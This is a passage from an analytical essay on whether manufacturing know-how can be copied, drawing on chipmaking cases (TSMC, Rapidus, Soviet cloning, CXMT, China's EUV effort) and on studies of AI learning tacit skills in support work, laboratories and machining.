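The later buildings may provide better evidence, because TSMC can recruit for them from a workforce that has already run a fab in Phoenix. TSMC expected to start moving machines into the second fab at the end of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for making 3-nanometre chips there in volume, about five years after TSMC began doing so in Taiwan. If the second fab needs far fewer people from Taiwan than the first and does equally well,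 TSMC will have shown that it can rebuild the human part of its know-how abroad within a few years.

### IBM and Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy government backing, is attempting something more difficult. It wants to make 2-nanometre chips in Chitose, Hokkaido, with a process from IBM. The two companies have worked together since 2022, and Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's research site in New York State to learn the process. Wedelek (2026) reported in *IBM otwiera nowe biuro w Japonii zacieśniając współpracę przy wdrożeniu litografii 2nm* that IBM opened an office in Chitose in October 2026.

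Rapidus has willing teachers as well as documents, but it has no working factory to copy. IBM provides the know-how but doesn't manufacture the chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás* (2026), a Hungarian news report. No IBM fab is making 2-nanometre chips in large numbers, so engineers can't settle disagreements by taking measurements at one. IBM may also lack some of the know-how that Rapidus needs for high yields, because people usually acquire it by running a fab at volume.

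Rapidus moved quickly through the early stages. It started its pilot line in April 2025, and by July 2026 it had a 2-nanometre prototype and was running the most advanced kind of printing machine. But James (2026) noted in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that no customer had committed to buying in volume.

In November 2026, reports appeared that Rapidus could make working transistors but not working SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, described combining the transistors into memory cells as considerably harder than making them. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the project, reported in *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* that Rapidus had needed stable production of this memory by the summer to stay on schedule and was at least months late. The Japanese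 government had by then allocated more than 2 trillion yen, about $13 billion, to the company.

The yield formula shows why a good transistor doesn't guarantee good memory. An advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of memory cells. If it has 300 million and one cell in a billion is faulty, the average chip has 0.3 faulty cells, and about 74% of chips have none. If one in 100 million is faulty, the average is three, and only about 5% of chips have none. Designers add spare cells to replace a few bad ones, but a laboratory that has made some excellent transistors could still be a long way from a product.

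Rapidus replied that it still intended to begin mass production in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year, and that details of its research were confidential (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). The plan changed on 3 December. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that the company would still start making standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028, but that its high-performance chips for AI data centres would wait until fiscal 2028 or later. A company executive attributed the change to growing demands from customers, which had slowed work on the more complex of two design kits, the files that tell chip designers what a particular process can make. It isn't public whether the memory problem contributed.

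TSMC's project in Arizona and Rapidus's in Hokkaido differ in too many ways to show whether a transfer needs a working factory and experienced staff. TSMC began with a process that was already in mass production, while Rapidus is building a new company and trying to manufacture a new type of transistor that even established chip makers have found hard. Rapidus's delays could come from the lack of a working factory, the difficulty of the technology or a shortage of experienced managers, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

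Rapidus is the closest thing to a replication test that people are now running. It has money, machines, documents and teachers, and mainly lacks experience making leading-edge chips in volume. If it ships standard chips by March 2028, a new organization will have gone from a partnership agreement to the leading edge in under six years. A capable AI with the same help should then be able to do the same within ten years.

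## What happened when outsiders copied chips

Unlike Rapidus, which has IBM's help, the Soviet Union tried to catch up with American chip makers for about 25 years without their help, while the US government tried to stop it. It had excellent physicists and mathematicians, spies abroad and, eventually, thousands of Western machines. Its engineers made chips and computers that worked, but usually years after the originals. These delays don't prove that outsiders can't copy a chip maker, because the copies did work and missing know-how is only one of several possible reasons they were late.

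### One for one

In October 1961 Texas Instruments announced a family of integrated circuits called the SN-51, and it began mass production the next year. The chips used the new planar process, in which engineers draw a circuit as a set of flat patterns and transfer them to silicon one after another. Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, brought an SN-51 home in his luggage from a year of study in Pennsylvania. According to Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, as retold in CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits*, Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, looked at the chip through a microscope and ordered Malin and some colleagues to copy it "one-for-one" in three months.

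The engineers opened the package, traced the pattern of transistors and resistors, and examined the structure of each region under a microscope. From this they produced working drawings and production documents. The drawings specified the chip, but making it took more than 300 operations, and the engineers had to master each one from scratch. About 250 people worked on this at a Moscow research institute. They concentrated on lithography, the printing of patterns with light, and built their own automatic equipment for washing wafers, coating them and growing oxide on them.

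Setting up pilot production took from 1962 to 1965. A factory in the town of Fryazino began preparing to make the chips in 1967 and began making them in earnest in 1969, about seven years after Texas Instruments. Engineers can see a finished chip's layout under a microscope, but they can learn little about how it was made, including how long the wafer stayed in the furnace.

The engineers clearly understood what they had copied, because Fryazino later made eleven circuits in the same family that had no Texas Instruments equivalent. But in 1970, a year after production began there, other Soviet factories were already making a more useful type of chip.

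The economist Kenneth Flamm (2024), reviewing *Chip War*, retells how American engineers who had defected persuaded Soviet politicians to build Zelenograd, a closed city meant to be a Russian Silicon Valley. The KGB also set up a directorate to collect Western technology. Meanwhile, Western chip makers were starting to buy their machines and materials from specialized suppliers, so anyone copying a chip maker also had to obtain or copy more and more of its suppliers' products. An AI that tried to rebuild TSMC but couldn't buy from ASML would have the same problem.

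### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers could also design good computers. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history of Soviet computing, the fastest machines in the world in 1968 were only a little over twice as fast as the BESM-6, which used entirely Soviet technology. But Soviet factories built only about 350 BESM-6s over the next 20 years. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had 5,500 working computers, and the United States had 62,500.

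That month, the Soviet Union and six of its allies agreed to clone IBM's System/360 computers instead of trying to surpass them. They called the project Ryad. IBM had designed the System/360 as a family of compatible machines with well-documented standards, so clones that followed those standards could run the large supply of software already written for it.

The partners showed the first six Ryad models in May 1973. They built about 5,000 machines over the next five years, while IBM sold about 35,000. They had hoped to have 35,000 in use by 1980, and never met more than a third of their yearly production goals. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) puts the first deliveries of each Ryad generation seven to eight years after IBM's. Allowing for quantity, quality and cost, the CIA thought ordinary users lagged by about four years more.

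The software was much easier to copy. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor, but that even a novice could start copying a program immediately. A copied program is ready to run, while a copied chip design still needs a fab that can make it. Diagrams of newer Western chips were easy to get, but Soviet factories increasingly lacked machines that could print such small features.

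### Buying and stealing the machines

The Soviet government therefore set out to get the machines. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two programmes. In one, a commission of senior defence officials collected requests from 12 industries for documents and single examples of Western equipment, and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. By the early 1980s the commission was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, and the agencies met about a third of them. It had roughly half a billion roubles (about $1.4 billion) a year for this.

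The other programme bought equipment in bulk for production lines, often through dummy companies and false export licences. In one year of the early 1970s it obtained 30 silicon crystal-growing machines and 99 diffusion furnaces from the United States, Japan and other countries. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, covering every stage from raw materials to final testing. The Pentagon estimated that this had narrowed the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

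The Pentagon was arguing for stricter export controls, so it had reason to stress how much the Soviet Union gained from Western technology. It reported that Soviet collectors brought home about 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents between 1976 and 1980. But by its count, Soviet designers used about half of the hardware and only a fifth of the documents to improve military equipment. The documents may have been less useful, or collectors may have gathered more of them because they were easy to carry.

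Some documents were extremely useful. Soviet officials estimated that papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years of development. Their radar designers were already good and could probably fill in whatever the papers left out. The Pentagon thought the main Soviet weakness was in getting advanced devices into mass production.

### The moving target

While the copiers work, the original maker moves on. For much of the industry's history, the number of components that fit on a given area of silicon doubled about every two years. If a copier is *L* years late and density doubles every *T* years, the leader's newest chips are denser than the copier's by a factor of

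2^(*L*/*T*).

With *T* = 2, a three-year lag leaves the copier behind by a factor of 2.8, and a five-year lag by a factor of about 5.7. The seven years between Texas Instruments and Fryazino correspond to a factor of 11, and ten years to a factor of 32.

A copier that takes five years to copy each generation stays 5.7 times behind, even if every copy is perfect. To catch up, it has to copy each generation faster than the last. This gets harder as the lag shrinks, since nobody can start taking a chip apart before it is on sale. The CIA's figure of one to four years for reverse engineering would alone leave a copier 1.4 to 4 times behind before its factory had made anything.

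Chips also become harder to copy. Suppose the leader brings out a new generation every two years, and each one takes the copier six months longer to copy than the one before. Over four generations, a five-year lag would grow to seven years, and the leader's advantage would grow from a factor of 5.7 to a factor of 11. The CIA's dates for Soviet copies of American microprocessor chips roughly fit this pattern.

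| American chip | Soviet copy | Date of copy | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 3002 | K589 | 1977 | 3 |
| Intel 8080A | K580 | 1978 | 5 |
| Texas Instruments SBP-0400 | K582 | 1979 | 4 |
| General Instrument CP-1600 | K581 | 1979 | 4 |
| AMD 2901 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 |

Seven chips are a small sample, and the CIA was unsure about two other matches, one of which would have been only four years late. The agency nevertheless expected the American lead to grow. It put that lead at three years or more for memory chips, four to six for microprocessors and more than ten for the fastest magnetic disks. It would have added several years if it had counted the quality and quantity of production.

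The Pentagon and the CIA therefore roughly agreed about chips in 1985, though one described a gap that had narrowed and the other expected it to widen. The Soviet Union had caught up a good deal while filling its factories with Western machines, but it then had to keep up with an industry that replaced those machines every few years.

A replication test can also have a moving target. If an AI took ten years to reproduce TSMC's present process exactly, and density doubled every three years, its chips would be about ten times less dense than TSMC's new ones. It would pass a test based on TSMC's present output but fail one that required matching the company at that time. Density has become a poor measure because chip makers now stack components vertically, but a copier would still have to keep up with falling prices and improving performance.

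### What held the copies back

The Soviet lag could have come from missing know-how, poor materials, bad incentives, secrecy, Western export controls or sabotage. The CIA's list of reasons was longer and included Soviet officials' worry that computers might help people spread anti-government information. The effects of some causes are easier to isolate than others.

**Materials.** In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in wires coated with a magnetic film. The contract included enough documentation for the Soviets to build duplicate factories. The company handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976. It was supposed to make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of the target for that period. According to the CIA, the problem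 was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

This is the cleanest of the Soviet cases, because the buyers had the machines and the documents. If the CIA was right about the metals, a team that knew everything the Japanese engineers knew would also have failed with them. But inexperienced workers may have caused some of the shortfall, and the Japanese company had a reason to blame the metal. Soviet chip makers also had trouble with silicon. They bought hundreds of tons of pure silicon from the West, and turned to illegal suppliers after Western governments restricted its export.

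**Incentives.** Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, often at the expense of quality, and gained little by taking risks on new technology. Research institutes designed products that had to be redesigned before factories could make them. Military work got priority for money, people and imported machines, and seems to have gone much better. Flamm mentions bugs that American investigators found in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow in the mid-1980s. Some dated from the mid-1970s and contained chips that impressed engineers at the National Security Agency.

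Soviet engineers could therefore make excellent chips when the state cared enough, but this doesn't show that they could run a good factory. A plant where only 2% of chips work can supply a few dozen surveillance bugs, but not a computer industry at a reasonable price.

**Secrecy.** Soviet institutes hid their work from one another, so engineers often repeated what others had done. Secrecy was probably strictest in military projects, which had the best results, so it can't be the main cause by itself. But it may have hurt civilian factories a lot by keeping military know-how from them.

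The chip gap between the Soviet Union and the West narrowed in the 1970s, when Western machines were arriving in large numbers. The United States tightened its export controls in 1979 and again after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, and by 1985 the CIA expected the gap to widen. The timing suggests that the controls mattered, but chips were also becoming much more complex in those years. Flamm points out that Miller plays down the effect of controls on the Soviet Union but calls them potentially devastating for China.

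In 1981 French intelligence gave the United States documents from a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, that showed what the KGB was trying to obtain. Gus Weiss, a White House official at the time, later wrote that the Americans responded by letting the KGB obtain flawed designs and doctored chips. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how much damage this did. But the sabotage began about 20 years after Shokin gave his order, so it can't explain why the Soviet Union was behind in the first place.

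Malin's team had to work out more than 300 operations, which is direct evidence that the engineers lacked know-how at the start. It is less clear how much they still lacked in 1985. American companies told the CIA that they owed much of their high yield to making chips in huge numbers, which quickly exposes faults. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. If so, Soviet engineers had far fewer chances to learn, whatever first kept output low, and their missing know-how was partly a result of the other problems.

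Western companies are a rough comparison. Flamm says that several tried to be "fast followers", letting others pay for the first round of research, and typically did badly. They had good materials, and competition gave them a strong incentive to succeed. He attributes their results to the learning curve, which gives early entrants a lasting cost advantage. This suggests that a copier would have struggled under any economic system. But Japanese companies overcame a late start to beat the Americans in memory chips in the 1980s.

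The evidence from Yerevan, the embassy typewriters and the dates of the sabotage can narrow the possible explanations, but it can't show how much of the rest of the lag was due to know-how, incentives or export controls, because all three affected the same factories at the same time. The Soviet Union is still another case of capable people failing to match the leaders, even with the original products and a great many documents.

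### The copied bomber

The Soviet Union had once copied a complicated machine, the American B-29 bomber, very well. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the plane exactly. Tupolev's team took one apart, flew another to test it and train crews, and kept the third as a reference.

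Soviet engineers copying the B-29 also had trouble with materials. American factories used aluminium sheet a sixteenth of an inch thick, but Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres, so the engineers had to decide for each part whether to use sheet that was slightly too thick or slightly too thin. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than five years after the B-29's first flight. It weighed only about 1% more than the B-29, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

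The Soviet Union built the Tu-4 and copied chips in the same planned economy and under the same secrecy, so neither planning nor secrecy made copying impossible. Stalin's personal interest in the Tu-4 probably helped a great deal. So did the experience of the aircraft industry, which already had a suitable engine under development that Tupolev used instead of copying the American one. Engineers can also measure most of what matters in an aircraft with simple instruments once they have taken it apart, whereas much of what matters in a chip is in the process used to make it.

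Bombers also improved more slowly than chips. The B-29 was still useful in 1947, although the first American jet bombers were about to replace it. A new chip would have been nearly six times as dense as a five-year-old one.

### East Germany's spies

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much stolen technology helped, whereas historians can usually say only that it did. The paper compares the flow of information from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 with changes in total factor productivity in different sectors of the economy. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used.

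"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) found that espionage significantly narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. Without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A 2017 version of the study found a somewhat smaller effect overall but a very large one in electronics, where espionage raised productivity by 41%, according to a summary by the American think tank ITIF (2020).

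In the 2017 version of the study, West Germany was 3.6 times as productive as East Germany, so East German productivity was about 0.28 of the West German level. If that ratio had been 13.3% lower without the spying, it would have been about 0.24, and West Germany would have been about 4.2 times as productive. This comparison is approximate because it combines figures from two versions of the study. Twenty years of spying were clearly worth the money, but at the end East Germany was still a little over a quarter as productive as West Germany.

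Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and it was larger in sectors already close to the West German frontier. Collins's physicists likewise needed a handful of facts among many, and had enough training to use them. A sector far behind probably couldn't do as much with a stolen document. If this holds for AI, a company's records would help a system much more if it already knew a lot about chipmaking.

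The study doesn't show whether any East German factory matched a Western one. It also can't show how much of the success came from documents alone, because informants could send samples and explain what they had seen.

### Samsung's recipe

In June 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with stealing the company's factory data to build a copy of one of its fabs in China, at a site 1.5 kilometres from Samsung's own plant in Xi'an. They said the data included the factory's layout and the conditions needed to keep its clean rooms free of impurities, and that he had hired about 200 people from Samsung and another Korean chip maker. He denied the charges. The fab was never built because a Taiwanese company that was supposed to invest about $6 billion withdrew, so we don't know whether the copy would have worked.

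ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016, went much further with Samsung's technology and is now China's largest maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes a plan that South Korean prosecutors attribute to CXMT's head of development, who had led DRAM development at Samsung. He allegedly planned to obtain Samsung's Process Recipe Plan by September 2016, recruit its key engineers by October, finish research in July 2017, and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018.

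The Process Recipe Plan listed more than 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment, consumable materials and production methods for each. Samsung had spent five years and well over a billion dollars developing the process, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). A former Samsung engineer named Jeon, already sentenced to seven years in prison, testified in August 2026 that CXMT began without even basic laboratories and had never planned to do its own research. In September, 채 reported in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (2026) that a former Samsung manager had admitted in an appeal court that CXMT used Samsung's process.

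CXMT was mass-producing advanced memory chips by 2023, about seven years after it was founded and well after the date in the alleged plan. It now has about 10% of the world market. A new organization can therefore get close to the leaders within a decade if it has a detailed recipe, experienced engineers and the chance to buy similar machines, three things the Soviet Union never had at once.

Samsung had written down a great deal of its know-how, and its rival CXMT allegedly wanted that recipe before anything else. This is evidence against the view that a leading chip maker's know-how can't be written down. But the planners scheduled the hiring of Samsung's engineers for only a month later, so they evidently expected to need people who had worked with the recipe. Since CXMT got both, we can't say what the recipe would have achieved alone.

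### China's attempt to copy ASML

ASML's most advanced machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls have kept ASML from selling them to China, so China has been trying to build its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. The government wanted it to make some by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

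The prototype still hadn't made any chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) described renewed Chinese claims of a breakthrough but said ASML was still far ahead.

The same month, a start-up in Shanghai showed a separate EUV light source, the device that supplies light to such a machine. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the company said 90% of it was Chinese, and that it was three to five years from mass production. Its power was 15 watts, while ASML needed about 250 watts before chip makers could use its machines for volume production. Each exposure needs a certain amount of light, so it would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts. The source would also have to run steadily for long periods, which Li names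 as the other main engineering problem.

China is also copying an older generation of printing machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) dates the start of mass production to July, about 20 years after ASML began selling such machines. James puts the Chinese target at five machines a year, while ASML makes about 130. Chinese companies are doing much better with the machines that etch wafers and deposit films on them. So the difficulty of copying varies a lot even within one factory, and lacking a single machine can stop an otherwise capable copier.

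The EUV project comes closer than the Soviet programme to separating know-how from the other causes. Its team has former ASML employees, plenty of money and strong government support, but it lacks ASML's suppliers, particularly the German company Zeiss, which makes the extremely smooth mirrors that focus the light. If the team fails, the lack of these suppliers could be the reason, so the failure would be weak evidence that the team's own know-how was the problem.

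The project may also show how much faster copying is than inventing. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale about 18 years later, in 2019. If the Chinese prototype makes working chips by 2030, its builders will have done the same in about five years, with the advantage of knowing it was possible and having colleagues who had done it. They would still be about ten years behind the chip makers that buy from ASML.

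## Whether AI can learn know-how that nobody wrote down

CXMT and China's lithography team both hired people who had already done the work they wanted to copy. An AI system might manage without such people by studying records of skilled people at work, such as transcripts, video and machine logs, or by experimenting until it found out what works. Cotra's replies to Lee rely on both methods, and researchers have begun to test each.

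### Studying skilled workers

The best evidence that software can pick up unwritten practice comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses in the United States. Chats averaged 40 minutes, and workers spent much of that time diagnosing the problem.

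An AI company took an early GPT language model and trained it further on the software company's past chats. Each chat was labelled with how long it took and whether the worker had solved the problem, and the training favoured the chats of the company's best workers. Nobody had to explain what those workers did differently, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. The software read each new chat and suggested replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. The worker could send, edit or ignore a suggestion.

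Only two people could run the training sessions for the new software, and managers spread each team over several sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. Colleagues doing the same job therefore started at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. The researchers compared changes in output between workers who had the software and those who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first, so this wasn't a randomized experiment. But each chat went to whoever was free, so the software's users didn't get easier problems.

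With the software, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced solved about 30% more, and workers with two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have the software. The best workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. Weaker workers also began to write more like stronger ones. When the software broke down, people who had used it still did better than before they got it, so they had learned something from it.

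We would expect these results if the software passed know-how from the best workers to the rest, since the best would then have little to gain. The links to documents may explain part of the improvement, but they can't easily explain why weaker workers started to write like their better colleagues.

A chip maker would find this harder to repeat. The software company already had a complete record of every chat, and it knew within an hour whether the worker had succeeded. A wafer takes months to make, so when a chip fails it is hard to tell which technician's decision caused it. The machines log their settings, but not the technician's reasons for changing them.

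The support software also gave no suggestions when it had seen too few similar cases, which would happen often at the leading edge of chipmaking. A system that learns only from people depends on those people to keep finding better methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noticed that top workers increasingly followed the suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. They warned that future versions might then have fewer good new solutions to learn from.

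Other trials have measured whether AI lets people do work they were never trained for. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, randomly gave some of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. Access raised their performance by 26–31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a similar trial with 573 consultants who attempted data science. The consultants did better with ChatGPT, though not as well as expert data scientists. Afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it, so they had not learned the skill themselves. That would matter to a company training its staff, but it doesn't affect whether an AI can do the work itself.

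### What payrolls suggest

If AI could already absorb experienced workers' know-how, employers might need fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such changes in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

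The three economists then rated how much each occupation depends on codified and on tacit knowledge. They measured codified knowledge mainly by the formal education a job requires, and tacit knowledge by the experience and on-the-job training it requires, along with activities such as coaching others. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. This is what we would expect if AI mostly replaced book learning and made experience more valuable.

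The link with codified knowledge is weaker than the link with tacit knowledge. It stops being statistically significant once the economists allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, while the link with tacit knowledge remains. They warn that neither link shows cause and effect, and that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT appeared.

The payroll study and the customer-support study measure different things, so their findings can both be true. The support company trained its software on its own best workers' chats. Most employers have used general AI products that weren't trained on their experienced staff's work, so payroll data is weak evidence of what AI could learn if companies recorded that work. The data does suggest that few companies have managed to teach AI their staff's know-how so far. And if firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will acquire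 that know-how, which is how MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the ability to design nuclear weapons might disappear.

### Learning by experiment

An AI that has no records of a skill can still experiment. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software proposes an experiment, machines carry it out and measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next experiment. Many of these laboratories use Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model to predict the result of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. It then chooses a setting with a good predicted result, while giving some weight to uncertainty because an uncertain setting might turn out much better than predicted.

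Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments, but random variation sets a limit. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a new recipe gives a higher yield than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of *d*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about

*n* = 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

wafers on each recipe, where *s* is the standard deviation of yield from wafer to wafer. If *s* is five percentage points, 16 wafers per recipe are enough to detect a five-point improvement, but she needs 400 to detect a one-point improvement. A busy fab can run the comparison on its ordinary production. A new fab that makes only a few trial wafers may have to wait a long time, and a cleverer analyst would have to wait too.

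Better measurement helps more than better analysis here. If the engineer found a measure of quality that varied half as much, she would need a quarter as many wafers. This is one reason Intel's engineers checked films and test structures long before the chips were finished. But an instrument measures only what somebody built it to measure. A machinist running a finger over a metal part can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch, which wouldn't show up on video.

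Real laboratory results are also messier than the ones scientists publish. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test of 100 routine tasks, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 because earlier tests relied on images and charts that scientists had picked for their papers. Everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Scientists rarely write this part of their work down, but an AI that learns by experiment would encounter it constantly.

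Automated laboratories have made discoveries within narrow limits. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes one that makes lead-free nanocrystals in tiny channels of fluid, another called CAMEO that searches for new inorganic materials, and Coscientist, which used the language model GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), Coscientist's developers tested it on six tasks and called it semi-autonomous. ChemCrow could use 18 chemistry tools, but it worked within a process that experts had designed. The same review describes a 2025 study in which a model's ability to answer questions about a field didn't reliably translate into laboratory competence. It also notes that some laboratories connect well to software but can do only a few mechanical tasks, while more dexterous ones are hard for an AI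 to control.

Chip processes are an obvious use for such methods. In a 2023 Nature paper, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, compared engineers with Bayesian algorithms on a simulated etching process, charging them for each virtual experiment. Experienced engineers made faster progress at the start, while the algorithms were much cheaper near the end, when the process needed only fine adjustment. Having an expert start and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with using experts alone.

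The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching, so the experts' early lead is a rough measure of the value of prior knowledge. Fong's colleagues at Intel had the same advantage when they chose the few questions worth an experiment. A language model that has read the published literature would start somewhere between the algorithms and the experts. Researchers are now comparing language models with the older algorithms. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) tests AI agents against Bayesian optimization on a physical colour-mixing task, and *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a July 2026 catalysis experiment whose title includes the claim that language models "do not replace chemists".

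### Novices with an AI adviser

Cotra imagined an AI directing unskilled workers through earpieces. A randomized trial in the summer of 2025 tested something similar in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

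Four of the 77 people with AI finished the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. There was good reason to expect the models to help, since OpenAI's o3 had just outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and other results suggest there was one. In one of the simpler tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the stage. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though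 anything from 0.7 to 2.6 times was plausible. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so, like the physicists in Glasgow, they seem to have learned a lot from watching somebody do the work.

Novices gained more from AI when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The novices would therefore have struggled even with an expert's hands-on skill. Newer models gave much better advice, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently.

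The case shows how easily people can blame a failure on a lack of tacit knowledge when it has another cause. If an AI directed unskilled workers in a fab and the yield was poor, we would need to check whether its instructions were right before concluding that the workers lacked knowledge that nobody could have put into words.

### The brass part

In one informal test of AI-written instructions, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype parts for rocket engines has given leading models the same task since GPT-4 came out in 2023. The models receive pictures of a small, slender brass part and have to write a detailed plan for making it on a lathe and a milling machine. Most machinists in a small workshop would consider the task routine.

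In April 2025 most models couldn't describe the part correctly. They missed holes and flat surfaces or described holes that weren't there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about a quarter of its attempts, but its plans didn't work. It often proposed clamping the part where a hole had to go. To stop the thin part from vibrating, it proposed the textbook remedy of supporting the far end, which would probably have bent the part. An experienced machinist might start with a much thicker bar and cut it to size in a single deep pass, so that the thick metal supports the thin part. Machinists learn this technique from one another, and it contradicts the usual advice.

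The researcher repeated the test on newer models, up to Claude Fable 5, and found that they had become somewhat better at seeing the part but had made little or no progress in reasoning about physical objects. This is one person's judgement of one part, but it contrasts with the models' enormous improvement at programming and mathematics over the same period.

The researcher's explanation, like that of Cowan, David and Foray, is that writing down every consideration would cost more than teaching an apprentice. Programmers don't record all their reasoning either, but their code shows in detail what they did, while a finished metal part shows much less about how it was made. Learning by trial is expensive too. The researcher caused thousands of dollars' worth of damage as a beginner, and a single mistake on a large machine can cost hundreds of thousands.

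The models in this test had to write a plan without touching anything. A model that could watch a machinist for a month, or practice on fifty brass bars and ruin them, might do much better. The test shows that reading nearly everything in print hasn't taught the models this trade, but it doesn't show that they couldn't learn it.

### Collins on language models

Collins, who studied the laser builders, has been writing about AI since the 1980s. He takes neural networks more seriously than older programs with hand-written rules. He thinks modern systems pick up new rules from a changing society, so their training is much more like how people learn to belong to a group.

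Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that learning from the internet is very different from growing up in a society. People learn their first language and a sense of right and wrong as children in a family, then join more specialized groups at school and at work. A language model skips these stages, and its developers try to correct its behaviour afterwards.

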